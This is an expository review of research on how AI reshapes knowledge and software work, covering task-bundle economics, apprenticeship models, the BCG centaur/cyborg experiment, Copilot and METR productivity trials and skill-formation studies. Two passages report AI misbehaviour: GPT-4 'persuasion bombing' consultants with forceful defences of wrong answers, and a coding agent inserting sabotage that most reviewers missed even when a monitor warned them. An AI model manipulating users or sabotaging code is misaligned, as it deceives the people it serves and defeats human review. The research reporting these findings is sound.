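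AI seldom takes over all of a job's tasks at once. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, cites a model by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson in which an occupation is a bundle of tasks and automation can reduce the expertise the occupation requires. Pay and the number of people who can enter the occupation then depend on which tasks are automated. If agents take over simple fixes and leave developers with system design and difficult faults, fewer people are qualified for the remaining work, and they can ask for higher pay. If agents take over the difficult programming and leave people to describe what customers want, more people can do the job, and pay should fall.

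In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) expect AI to have a mix of two effects. It could dilute the value of most people's expertise while amplifying that of a few, and it could open occupations such as software development, law and health care to more people with suitable training and tools. They think the balance depends partly on how people choose to develop and deploy the technology.

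Supervisory engineering work is hard to place in this scheme. Writing a standard function takes little expertise for an experienced developer, so handing it to an agent leaves a job that demands more expertise. For a beginner, the same function may be the hardest task of the week, and delegating it may leave a less expert job. The title "developer" can therefore cover one job that is becoming more exclusive and another that is becoming easier to enter, and average pay for the occupation could fail to show either change.

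### When a worker does not know that it is stuck

In Garicano's model, a worker refers every problem it cannot solve to someone above it. The agents that built the invoice feature did not do this, because they had no sign that they had missed something. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that an AI error looks like a correct answer to anyone without the relevant expertise. In this model, the firm has human workers check everything the AI does, but they can only check problems they could have solved themselves. Human experts above them still answer their questions.

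Checking uses up much of the time that AI saves. Suppose AI handles a share *r* of the problems and gets a fraction *q* of them wrong. Checking a result takes a fraction *v* of the time that doing the work by hand would take, and correcting an error takes a fraction *f*. The workers' total time, which would be 1 without AI, is

(1 − r) + (v + qf)r

If *v* is 0.4, *f* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, AI that does half the work saves only 22% of the workers' time.

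In this setting, the firm hires fewer workers but wants them to know more. They need to know at least as much as the AI to check its results. With fewer workers, it also costs less to hire more knowledgeable ones, who have fewer questions for the expensive experts. When the AI is more reliable, workers spend less time correcting it, so the firm needs even fewer of them and tends to raise the entry requirement.

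As AI does more of the work, the span of control first narrows and then widens. With the error rate above and the other values from one of Xu and colleagues' graphs, a firm has 3.4 workers per expert without AI, 3.3 when AI does half the work, and 6.5 when AI does 80% of it. The ratio dips because the number of workers at first falls slightly faster than the number of experts. The dip is tiny here, but it distinguishes this model from Farach's, in which AI widens spans from the start. Xu and colleagues warn firms against removing layers of management too early, when they may still need experienced people to handle exceptions and control quality.

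Their results change when AI helps workers do the job instead of doing it for them. The firm can then hire people who know less, because AI extends what each can do. It can do the same if it uses AI at the expert level, either to answer workers' questions or help experts answer them faster. Xu and colleagues call this "deskilling", by which they mean that new hires need less knowledge, not that anyone loses ability. They think the recent weakness in junior hiring fits better with firms using AI to replace workers' tasks than to assist workers.

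Two of the model's assumptions are doubtful for technical work. The first is that workers catch every error they are able to catch, which contradicts the research on complacency. The second is that checking an answer takes as much knowledge as producing it. This is reasonable for an error such as a missing access rule, because a reviewer has to think of the rule to notice that it is missing. But a computer can check a formal proof that no one on the team could have written, so the entry requirement for checking may rise much less in mathematics than in software design.

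### When knowledge does not fit on one scale

The models so far rank everyone, human or AI, from less to more knowledgeable, so a solver can handle anything a worker can, and more. AI agents do not fit that ranking well. A coding agent may know far more programming languages than its supervisor but far less about the company's customers.

In the model in *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024), solving a problem requires enough knowledge in each of two dimensions. AI is better than people in one dimension and worse in the other. It tries every problem first and passes the ones it can't solve to a human, who spends as long on each as on a new problem. The human can't solve all of them either. Human pay in this model equals the probability that the person solves a problem the AI has failed to solve.

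Suppose a developer and an agent are given 100 problems. Both could solve 20 of them, only the agent could solve 40, only the developer could solve 20, and neither could solve the last 20. Working alone, the developer would solve 40% of the problems. If the agent goes first, 40 problems reach the developer, who solves 50% of them. The agent makes the developer's time more productive, mostly by removing problems the developer could not have solved. This could not happen if ability were measured on a single scale, because the solver (here, the developer) could then solve every problem a worker (here, the agent) could.

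Now the agent improves in its weak dimension, learning to solve four problems that used to need the developer and ten that neither could solve. The developer receives 26 problems and solves 16 of them, or 62%, so pay rises even though fewer problems need a human. If the agent had instead learned to solve eight of the developer's problems and four that neither could solve, the developer would solve 12 out of 28, or 43%, and pay would fall. Pay can therefore rise, at least for a while, even as the number of things only people can do shrinks.

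This result holds only if the person and the AI cannot fully combine their partial knowledge. If they can, any problem the AI newly masters in its weak dimension is one the two were already solving together, and pay always falls. Cyborgs combine their knowledge with the AI's turn by turn. This plausibly means that a skilled cyborg earns more than a supervisor who receives only failed tasks, but has more to lose when AI catches up.

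### Where the next solvers come from

Most of these models take people's knowledge as given. In practice, solvers usually spent years as workers, doing routine tasks that AI can now do. Models of apprenticeship treat the work done in those years as something workers give in exchange for training.

The risk that a rival will hire a trained employee gives companies a reason not to pay for general training. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains how professional firms get around this by charging clients for juniors' work. A law firm may bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which covers the cost of training before the associate can leave. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Luis Rayo, who developed the theory with Garicano, calls this work the currency with which apprentices buy knowledge. If AI reviews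 contracts almost for free, juniors' review work loses its value as payment for training.

Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, find that AI has two opposing effects on the training bargain. Juniors have to know more than before to be of any use, but AI can also make fully trained people more productive. The paper divides the output of a fully trained person by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If this ratio is above *e*, about 2.72, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. For instance, if that novice brings in $100,000 a year, the guarantee holds when the trained person brings in at least $272,000.

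Below the threshold, the senior has less knowledge left to sell, and the training period shortens. Garicano and Rayo warn that further progress in AI could then make the career unviable. In software, a junior who can add something to an agent's work from the first month may still be worth training, but one who only passes on the agent's output is not, unless the employer is willing to pay for the learning itself.

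Automation can reduce how much juniors learn even when they keep their jobs. In Ide's model, novices learn by working alongside an expert and later become as skilled as that expert. Suppose there are as many experts as novices, and each project needs ten units of routine work, four of which machines do. Each working expert then needs six novices, so the best sixth of the experts employ and train the entire next generation. If machines take over three more units, each expert needs only three novices, and the best third do the training. Every novice still has a job and output rises immediately, but the average mentor is less skilled, so productivity grows more slowly from then on.

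Novices would pay to stay with the best mentors if they could, but they have no savings and cannot borrow against skills that a lender can neither verify nor seize, so the most they can offer is to work for free. The slowdown also disappears if AI saves the best experts enough supervision time to run more projects and take on as many novices as before. Ide thinks the early evidence does not support this outcome, and suggests that generative AI may not yet save enough time or that limits on human attention may hold experts back.

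The assumption that people learn from the experts near them has some support in software. Ide cites research at a Fortune 500 company, where younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. A junior engineer who spends the day working with AI agents may get fast answers but little of that feedback.

Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, look at the same pipeline from the firm's side. Each year some seniors leave, and some juniors learn enough to replace them. In the long run, the flows balance when

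juniors per senior = a/(q(1 − b))

where *a* is the share of seniors who leave each year, *b* is the share of juniors who leave, and *q* is a junior's chance of qualifying that year. If these are 10%, 20% and 10%, the firm has 1.25 juniors per senior, and its staff forms a pyramid. If AI doubles the speed of learning, the ratio halves to about 0.6, and the firm becomes a diamond, with more people in the middle than at the base.

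Productivity does not appear in the formula, so if AI only makes people more productive, the firm eventually returns to its old proportions. Before then, it may stop hiring juniors because it has more seniors than it needs, run short of seniors some years later, and then hire juniors in a rush. Friebel and colleagues call the juniors who started their careers during the freeze a "lost cohort"; those who come next benefit from the shortage. A few years of weak junior hiring would therefore not show that the junior role is disappearing.

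Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, study an economy in which workers learn from the tasks they perform and some become managers. Some economies can settle into either a high-learning or a low-learning state. Cheaper automation makes people better off in the high-learning state, but in the low-learning state it pushes the economy into what Afrouzi and colleagues call a "human-capital trap". Two countries or industries could adopt the same AI and end up with very different supplies of experienced supervisors.

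The proposed remedies are mostly substitutes for the routine work that juniors used to do in exchange for training. Kellogg Insight lists contracts under which trainees accept lower pay for longer after training, public grants or loans for apprenticeships, and university courses that make graduates more capable than AI before they start work. Rayo prefers the last option and would have universities teach general principles that help people direct AI and judge its output. But if much of the knowledge juniors need is tacit, as in Garicano's original model, universities can teach only part of it, and employers would still have to give juniors some work that an agent could do faster.

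## A field experiment on cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators

In most of the economic models, the firm decides how to divide work between people and AI. In 2023, staff at the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) decided this for themselves, while a company platform logged their exchanges with an AI chatbot. Researchers developed the cyborg model of working with AI by analyzing what the staff did.

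### Two names from 2023

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 758 BCG consultants and GPT-4, then the most capable model available. The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after some training in how to write prompts. About half of the consultants developed a new shoe in 18 steps, from first ideas to marketing copy. The others worked on a business case that GPT-4 tended to get wrong.

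On the shoe task, consultants who had AI completed about 12% more of the steps, worked about 25% faster and produced better answers than colleagues without it. On the business case, they were right less often. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called this pattern a "jagged technological frontier" because AI can do some tasks but not others that seem equally hard to a person.

The researchers looked at how the consultants who solved the case correctly with GPT-4 had worked. They called one group centaurs, a term the chess champion Garry Kasparov had used for people and computers playing together. Centaurs divide the work, doing some parts themselves and giving others to AI. The researchers called the other group cyborgs, a word Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined in 1960. Cyborgs work with AI on every part, sometimes starting a sentence for it to finish. The same person could be a centaur on one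 kind of task and a cyborg on another. Both names originally described ways of succeeding, and the researchers had not yet named the group that simply copied GPT-4's answers.

People concerned with AI safety had begun using "cyborg" in a similar way a few months earlier. In February 2023, Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous writer janus published "Cyborgism" on the online forum LessWrong. They wanted to use language models to speed up alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, without handing that research to autonomous agents. This was partly for safety, since a system that pursues goals by itself may pursue the wrong ones. Their cyborg was a researcher who steered a model closely, supplying the goals and long-term direction while the model supplied ideas and text. The post was a proposal that did not measure whether cyborgs did better research, and it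 predates agents that can work for hours. But it gives a reason for close steering that is separate from speed or quality, because it aims to keep people in control of where the research goes.

### A case designed to mislead GPT-4

The business case resembled those BCG uses in job interviews. A fictional company has three brands, and its chief executive wants to know which one to invest in to increase revenue. Each consultant received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders, and had to write a 500 to 750 word memo recommending a brand and suggesting ways to improve it. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews pointed to a different brand from the one GPT-4 tended to recommend when a user only pasted in all the material.

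The peer-reviewed version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* gives these results for the case:

| | Consultants | Recommended the right brand | Persuasiveness and coherence (1–10) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 129 | 84% | 5.9 | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 71% | 6.9 | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and prompt training | 125 | 60% | 7.3 | 26 minutes |

The graders who scored the memos for persuasiveness did not know which brand was right, and they gave higher marks to memos written with AI whether or not the recommendation was correct. By the paper's estimates, a wrong memo written with AI scored about 7, while a correct memo written without it scored about 6. A supervisor who reads only the finished memo would therefore tend to prefer the wrong one.

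### Who chooses the steps and who chooses the method

Steven Randazzo and colleagues published a fuller analysis in the December 2025 working paper *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators*. It covers nearly 5,000 exchanges between GPT-4 and 244 consultants, a number equal to the combined size of the two AI groups in the table. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026), written by four of the same researchers, uses two questions to define how each person worked: who selects what needs to be done, and who decides how to do it.

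| | Person decides how | AI largely decides how |
|---|---|---|
| **Person selects what to do** | Centaur (14%) | Cyborg (60%) |
| **AI selects what to do** | Nobody | Self-automator (27%) |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Everyone had to answer the same question from the chief executive, so "what to do" here means choosing the steps, such as comparing the brands' growth or searching the interviews for an explanation. That is a smaller decision than a developer makes when deciding what a new feature must do.

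Centaurs used GPT-4 to get background information, learn methods and polish their own text. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a consultant who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate between 2013 and 2017, then did the calculation in Excel. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe another who worked out a recommendation, then gave GPT-4 the supporting facts to turn into a memo. Some centaurs were uneasy about taking credit for text that AI had written.

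Cyborgs brought GPT-4 into every step. They split the case into smaller questions, told it to act as a consultant and added data to rerun an analysis. They also asked it to check its own work, pointed out contradictions, argued with its conclusions and accepted only some of its advice.

Self-automators pasted all the material into a single prompt and finished in one or two exchanges with GPT-4. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 44% of them, or about 29 people, changed nothing in GPT-4's text, and the rest made only superficial edits. All 244 consultants together averaged about 20 exchanges, so the other two groups must have averaged more than 25, or roughly one a minute.

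These differences don't always show up in a company's statistics. Candelon and colleagues point out that a cyborg who argues with the AI over many drafts and accepts the last one can look the same in the data as a self-automator who accepts the first. A company that judges diligence by how much AI text employees edit would treat the two alike.

In the fourth combination, AI would select the steps and the person would decide how to carry them out. Candelon and colleagues explain its absence by saying that people who give up control over what to work on tend to give up control over how as well. The setting could equally explain it, because GPT-4 could write the whole memo and a consultant who let it choose the steps had little reason to carry them out by hand. The combination is easier to imagine where AI cannot do the work itself, for example if it chose the next experiment in a laboratory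 and a technician decided how to run it.

By these two questions, someone who supervises agents counts as a cyborg, because they choose what to do and leave the method to AI. But cyborgs also work in constant exchange with AI, and a developer who specifies the invoice feature and comes back an hour later does not, so findings about cyborgs may not apply. A developer who only forwards the customers' request and lets the agents work out what the file should contain is closer to a self-automator.

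### Accuracy, persuasiveness and arguing with the model

Centaurs recommended the right brand most often. Centaurs and cyborgs did about equally well on persuasiveness, and self-automators did worse, according to Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*, an article from MIT's business school.

Candelon and colleagues rank the three groups by accuracy without giving percentages, but the results for the whole experiment narrow the possibilities. If the 244 consultants are the two AI groups, about 159 of them, or 65%, chose the right brand. About 34 were centaurs, who did better than the rest, so the other 210 or so were right about 60% to 65% of the time. The lower figure assumes that every centaur was right. Consultants without AI were right 84% of the time, so the cyborgs and self-automators together did much worse than people who had no chatbot. The centaurs' accuracy is less certain because there were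 so few of them. If 80% of the 34 were right, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way.

The cyborgs' result is more surprising because they followed the usual advice to question the output and ask GPT-4 to validate it. Some still accepted a wrong answer after GPT-4 produced a confident defence of it. Stackpole (2026), writing for *Harvard Business Review*, describes this as "persuasion bombing". When BCG consultants challenged an analysis, the model generated more forceful arguments for it, with appeals to credibility, logic and emotion, instead of revising it. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, concludes in an MIT Sloan article that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture", which relies on a person to check what AI produces, "is compromised".

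That conclusion is too broad, because the finding concerns checks made inside the conversation, where the model that gave the doubtful answer also generates the arguments for it. A consultant can go back to the interview notes, and a developer can run the code, without relying on those arguments. According to Stackpole, the researchers advise people to validate results outside their direct exchanges with the AI. This is often easier in technical work than in consulting, because a memo about brands has no equivalent of a software test or a proof checker. But tests can also miss the decisive detail, as they did with the invoice leak.

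### The evidence on skill

Candelon and colleagues also claim that centaurs deepened their domain expertise (their knowledge of the business problem and the methods for solving it), which they call "upskilling". According to them, cyborgs learned to work with AI, which they call "newskilling", and self-automators gained neither kind of skill.

The accounts differ on whether cyborgs gained any domain expertise. Candelon and colleagues write that cyborgs "maintained" it by staying engaged. Walsh writes that they gained little, and quotes another author, Katherine Kellogg: "They weren't upskilling themselves with domain expertise like centaurs." Both can be true if their domain knowledge stayed about the same. But "maintained" could suggest that their way of working prevented deskilling. The experiment could not show that, because consultants with AI spent about half an hour on the case on average,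 which is too short a time to lose professional expertise.

The researchers do not appear to have tested skill after the task. Consultants solved a similar case without AI at the start, which measured their ability. But in the design that Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe, a survey and interviews followed the main case, with no further case to solve unaided. The claims about learning therefore seem to rest on what people typed and said afterwards. Someone who asks for a growth formula and then applies it has plausibly learned something, or at least refreshed a memory, but whether the knowledge lasted is unknown.

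The cyborgs practised getting GPT-4 to revise, expand and explain its answers, and may well have become better at it. But recognising when AI is wrong is also an important part of working with it, and the cyborgs did this less well than the centaurs, who had used GPT-4 less. Some of the cyborgs' techniques may also be of little use with newer models.

Other workers' accounts are more mixed. *Skill Development, Maintenance, Erosion, and Revaluation* groups knowledge workers' reports of how AI affected their skills into the four outcomes in its title. Some people learned from AI's output, while others became less able to do a task without it. Those who noticed little or no change had often used AI selectively and critically. Centaurs are defined by selective use, so this fits better with their keeping their skills than with their improving them.

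Performance with AI is also easy to mistake for learning. In a later experiment with more technical tasks, BCG found that consultants with no experience of coding or statistics could write code and apply machine learning models when they had GPT-4. That could change which jobs a company gives them, but only a test without AI could show whether they can write the code, or find a mistake in it, themselves.

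### People chose how to work

The experiment randomly assigned access to GPT-4, but the consultants chose how to use it, so the comparison between centaurs and cyborgs is observational. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suspected that people's skill, their practice with AI and their views of it influenced which way of working they adopted.

Differences between people could produce the ranking even if their way of working made no difference. Suppose strong analysts solve the case 85% of the time and weaker ones 55%, however they use AI. If 80% of centaurs but only 40% of cyborgs are strong analysts, centaurs will be right 79% of the time and cyborgs 67%. In the peer-reviewed analysis, consultants who had solved the unaided case at the start were about 11 percentage points more likely to solve the main case, after allowing for AI access and some personal characteristics. Comparing centaurs and cyborgs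 who did equally well on the unaided case would remove part of the bias, but would leave differences in care and motivation.

Candelon and colleagues stress that everyone had the same tools and task, and that nobody received different instructions about how to work with AI. But if the 244 consultants are the two AI groups, 125 of them had received videos and documents on how to use GPT-4 effectively. This training was the only part of how people used AI that was randomly assigned. It seems to have lowered accuracy, since the trained group was right 60% of the time and the untrained group 71%, though the difference is only marginally significant. One possible reason is that training made people trust GPT-4 more. Trained consultants in the shoe experiment also kept more of its text, although Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that this could equally reflect better prompting.

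The shares of the three groups may not be typical of other workplaces either. BCG's consultants are highly selected. They knew that researchers were studying them, and good results could help their careers. Lifshitz told Walsh that self-automation is probably much more common in ordinary organisations. That seems plausible, because even with these incentives the self-automators in this study chose to do almost nothing themselves.

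### When an agent can work alone for hours

Copying from GPT-4 worked poorly on the business case but well on the shoe task. Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured how much of GPT-4's text consultants kept in their shoe answers, on a scale from 0 (every character changed) to 1 (none changed). The most common average was about 0.87, which can mean changing only a few words, and people who kept more of the text tended to get higher marks. The evidence against self-automators therefore comes from a single task, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 got it wrong. They acknowledge in the peer-reviewed paper that a new model can make AI capable of such a task.

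Constant exchange with an AI also takes up all of a person's attention, which hardly mattered in a half-hour exercise. In an invented example, a developer can build a feature with a chatbot in three hours and get it right 85% of the time, or spend 45 minutes specifying and reviewing an agent's work and get it right 65% of the time. Working closely with the chatbot takes 2.25 hours longer and lowers the chance of an error by 20 percentage points. It is worth the time if an error would add more than 2.25/0.2, or about 11, hours of work. If the agent improves to 80%, the threshold rises to 45 hours.

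The loss from a leak of customers' invoices could easily exceed the value of 45 hours of work, while the loss from a misplaced button would not. The example suggests that close collaboration will remain worthwhile longest where mistakes are expensive. This holds only if working closely makes the result more accurate, which the business case gives some reason to doubt. The centaurs' approach may be a better use of the time. A developer could write the rules about who may download which invoices by hand and give the rest of the feature to agents. This would keep the developer in practice at the most consequential part of the job without having to discuss every line with an AI.

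*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) also gives a reason not to assume that AI assistance helps. It tested language models on seven real-world work tasks, both doing the work alone and guiding a worker who does it. On five of the tasks, the model that did the work best alone was not the best guide. On three tasks, the worker did better with no guidance than with guidance from any of the models, and only one model's guidance helped on average. If the same is true of people who work with AI all day, a company that buys the best autonomous agent may not be getting the best assistant for its cyborgs.

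## Controlled experiments on output and skill

In the BCG experiment, consultants spent about half an hour on an invented case. Several experiments with software developers instead measured output on their real work, some of them for months. Other studies tested what people could still do after losing access to the AI. Less experienced developers have had the largest gains in output, but they also have the most left to learn, so output figures alone can make the overall effect look better than it is.

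### Autocomplete at three companies

In 2022 and 2023, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave randomly chosen developers early access to GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed the results in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. Microsoft's trial included 1,746 developers and Accenture's included 320. The electronics manufacturer invited about 3,000 developers in random order over several weeks, so those still waiting served as the comparison group.

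The main measure was the number of pull requests a developer completed each week. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before it is added. In the combined data on 4,867 developers, using Copilot raised the number of pull requests completed each week by 26%.

Estimating that figure took an extra step because many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks. Comparing users with non-users would mix the tool's effect with differences between the people. Cui and colleagues instead compared developers who were randomly offered access with those who were not, in effect dividing the difference in output by the difference in adoption. Suppose the group with access produces 10% more pull requests, and its adoption rate is 40 percentage points higher. If the offer affects output only through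 use of the tool, the effect on developers who used it because of the offer is 10%/0.4, or 25%. A manager who only offers the tool would probably see a gain closer to 10%.

The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error of 10.3 points implies a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%. The estimates by company were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the third company, and only Microsoft's is statistically distinguishable from zero. Accenture abandoned another experiment after layoffs affected 42% of its participants. Including a rough estimate from that experiment lowers the combined figure to 21%.

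Microsoft's newer and more junior developers raised their output by 27% to 39%, and senior ones by 8% to 13%, according to Walsh's *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*. The researchers never saw the code, so they had only indirect signs of its quality. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of pull requests, but at Accenture the success rate for compiling code (turning it into a working program) fell by 17%.

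### Experienced developers on code they knew

METR's 2025 trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), produced a very different result. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict quality standards. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether to allow AI on each task.

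The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%.

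Developers could also ignore the AI on tasks that allowed it, so a developer who knew it was slowing the work down could have stopped using it. Their misjudgement therefore helps explain the slowdown. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the lost time hard to notice. In a later survey by METR (2026), METR's own staff gave lower estimates of AI's value to their work than any other group, perhaps because they had the trial in mind.

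Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they kept. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes and found some support for five: over-optimism, the developers' familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, the AI's unreliability, and unwritten knowledge about each project that the AI lacked. The sample is too small to show how much each contributed.

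### Why both results can be right

The study at the three companies measured output by the number of pull requests, which can rise if people divide the same work into smaller pieces. METR instead defined the tasks before randomly assigning them and measured how long each one took.

Suppose a developer normally completes ten tasks a week, with one pull request for each. If each task takes 19% longer with AI, the developer finishes 8.4 tasks. But if AI also leads the developer to split each task into 1.5 pull requests, the weekly number of pull requests rises 26%, to 12.6. Nothing suggests that developers at the three companies split their work this much, and Cui and colleagues expect the typical size of a pull request to stay fairly stable within a company. But METR's trial shows that such measures can mislead. When developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast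 task time, yet took longer to finish their tasks.

Differences between the people and their projects probably explain more. METR's participants were experts on their own code, and the slowdown was greater on tasks they knew better. Senior developers at Microsoft also gained little. But Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers with Copilot built a very basic web server 56% faster. That task requires no knowledge of an existing program and resembles many examples in the AI's training data. The tools also differed. A developer can reject a suggested line in a second but may spend several minutes prompting a chatbot before finding that its answer is useless.

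### A second trial and its missing tasks

METR (2026) began another trial in August 2025 with the newest tools. The 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, AI reduced completion time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

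METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to work without AI.

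Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the other six. Across all ten tasks, AI saves 20 hours out of 100, or 20%. If the developer withholds from the trial three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will measure a saving of five hours out of 70, or about 7%.

An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), fits this pattern. It estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the withheld tasks resembled those tasks, the true average speedup was higher than the measured average. METR also thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound, but says the data is only very weak evidence of how much higher the true speedup is.

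Agents caused other problems. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and then had trouble saying how long the task had taken. Some took on different kinds of tasks because they had agents. Some were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

METR's possible remedies include shorter experiments with higher pay, giving everyone the same fixed task, and randomising developers instead of tasks. Its pilot with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, described earlier, used a fixed task but had no group working without AI. It is therefore hard to establish by experiment how much developers gain from current agents compared with using no AI, partly because those who value agents most are the least willing to give them up.

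### An interface for supervising several agents

When everyone has agents, researchers can still compare ways of supervising them. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *ParallelPilot* with 16 developers and researchers at one company. They had first interviewed 14 colleagues, who typically ran three coding sessions at once and often did not notice when an agent had stalled or was waiting for an answer.

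ParallelPilot runs alongside a developer's usual tools and has three parts. A planning screen flags tickets (written requests for changes) that would alter the same file or depend on each other, and proposes which tickets to run at the same time. A logger records and summarises each agent's session. A dashboard shows every task as a card, which blinks when an agent needs attention.

Each participant worked on two small applications, one with ParallelPilot and one without, in an order that varied between participants. They had 20 minutes and six tickets for each application. Without ParallelPilot, they could still open several Copilot sessions and keep their own notes.

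| Average per participant | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed them (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

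All these differences are statistically significant except the one in perceived control. Participants were also no more confident that their interventions had put an agent back on course. The dashboard showed when an agent needed help but not how to help it, and an agent that looked busy could still be doing the wrong thing.

The gain in speed may not carry over to ordinary work, because participants did not have to review or merge the code. Review limits the span of control in the fan-out calculation, so 3.25 is the number of agents people could keep busy, not the number whose work they could verify. Participants also watched a video on supervising parallel agents before they used ParallelPilot, and its advice may account for some of the improvement. But of the eight participants who used ParallelPilot first, six applied what they had learned when they later worked without it, which probably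 reduced the measured benefit.

Leaving out review matters because people are poor at reviewing. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitoring system explicitly warned them, 56% accepted malicious code. Developers most often failed because they had barely reviewed the code.

Some participants said they knew the code less well when using ParallelPilot. One described "giving up my internal representation", and another reported not thinking as hard. Two explained that checking each session by hand had forced them to reconstruct what every agent was doing, which reinforced their memory of it. The dashboard spared them this work, so they also lost its benefit to memory. This evidence comes from interviews, since Long and colleagues did not test participants' knowledge of the code, but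 it matches what would be expected from Bainbridge's argument about displays that are too easy to read.

### Three claims about skill

People who worry that AI will erode skills may have any of three things in mind, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | Example | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| People lose an old skill | A developer who used to write database queries easily now struggles without an agent | Repeated unaided tests of experienced people, some of whom work with AI and some without |
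| People fail to form a new skill | A beginner delivers many features but never learns to find a fault | Unaided tests of learners who practised with or without AI |
| People no longer need the skill | Neither developer can write a query by hand, and the company's software is as good as before | The quality of finished work, including when the AI fails |

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses "deskilling" only for an experienced developer's loss of skill and "never-skilling" for a beginner's failure to learn. The distinction matters to employers because an expert may need to keep practicing, while a beginner needs to learn the skill. People may also no longer need a skill they have lost or never learned. For example, most people who own calculators have become slower at long division, but few are worse off for it.

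### Learning a library with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether developers fail to learn a new skill when they use AI. They recruited 52 developers, most of them junior, who had used the programming language Python at least weekly for over a year. None knew Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something.

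After a warm-up without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes to write two features with Trio, using starter code and a short explanation of the concepts. Half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the correct solution on request. The other half had web search and documentation, according to Engineer's Codex. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They knew about the quiz beforehand, but the researchers had also encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

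The group with AI scored 50% on average and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where both researchers work. The gap may be slightly smaller, since Engineer's Codex reports it as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on debugging questions. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. Some people in that group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

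People without AI made more errors, including some with Trio's main concepts. Shen and Tamkin suspect that these participants got better at debugging because they had to resolve the errors themselves. If so, beginners who make fewer errors because they use an assistant also get less practice at debugging.

The researchers watched the screen recordings and found six styles of using AI:

| Style of use | People | Average time | Quiz score |
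|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI debug or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

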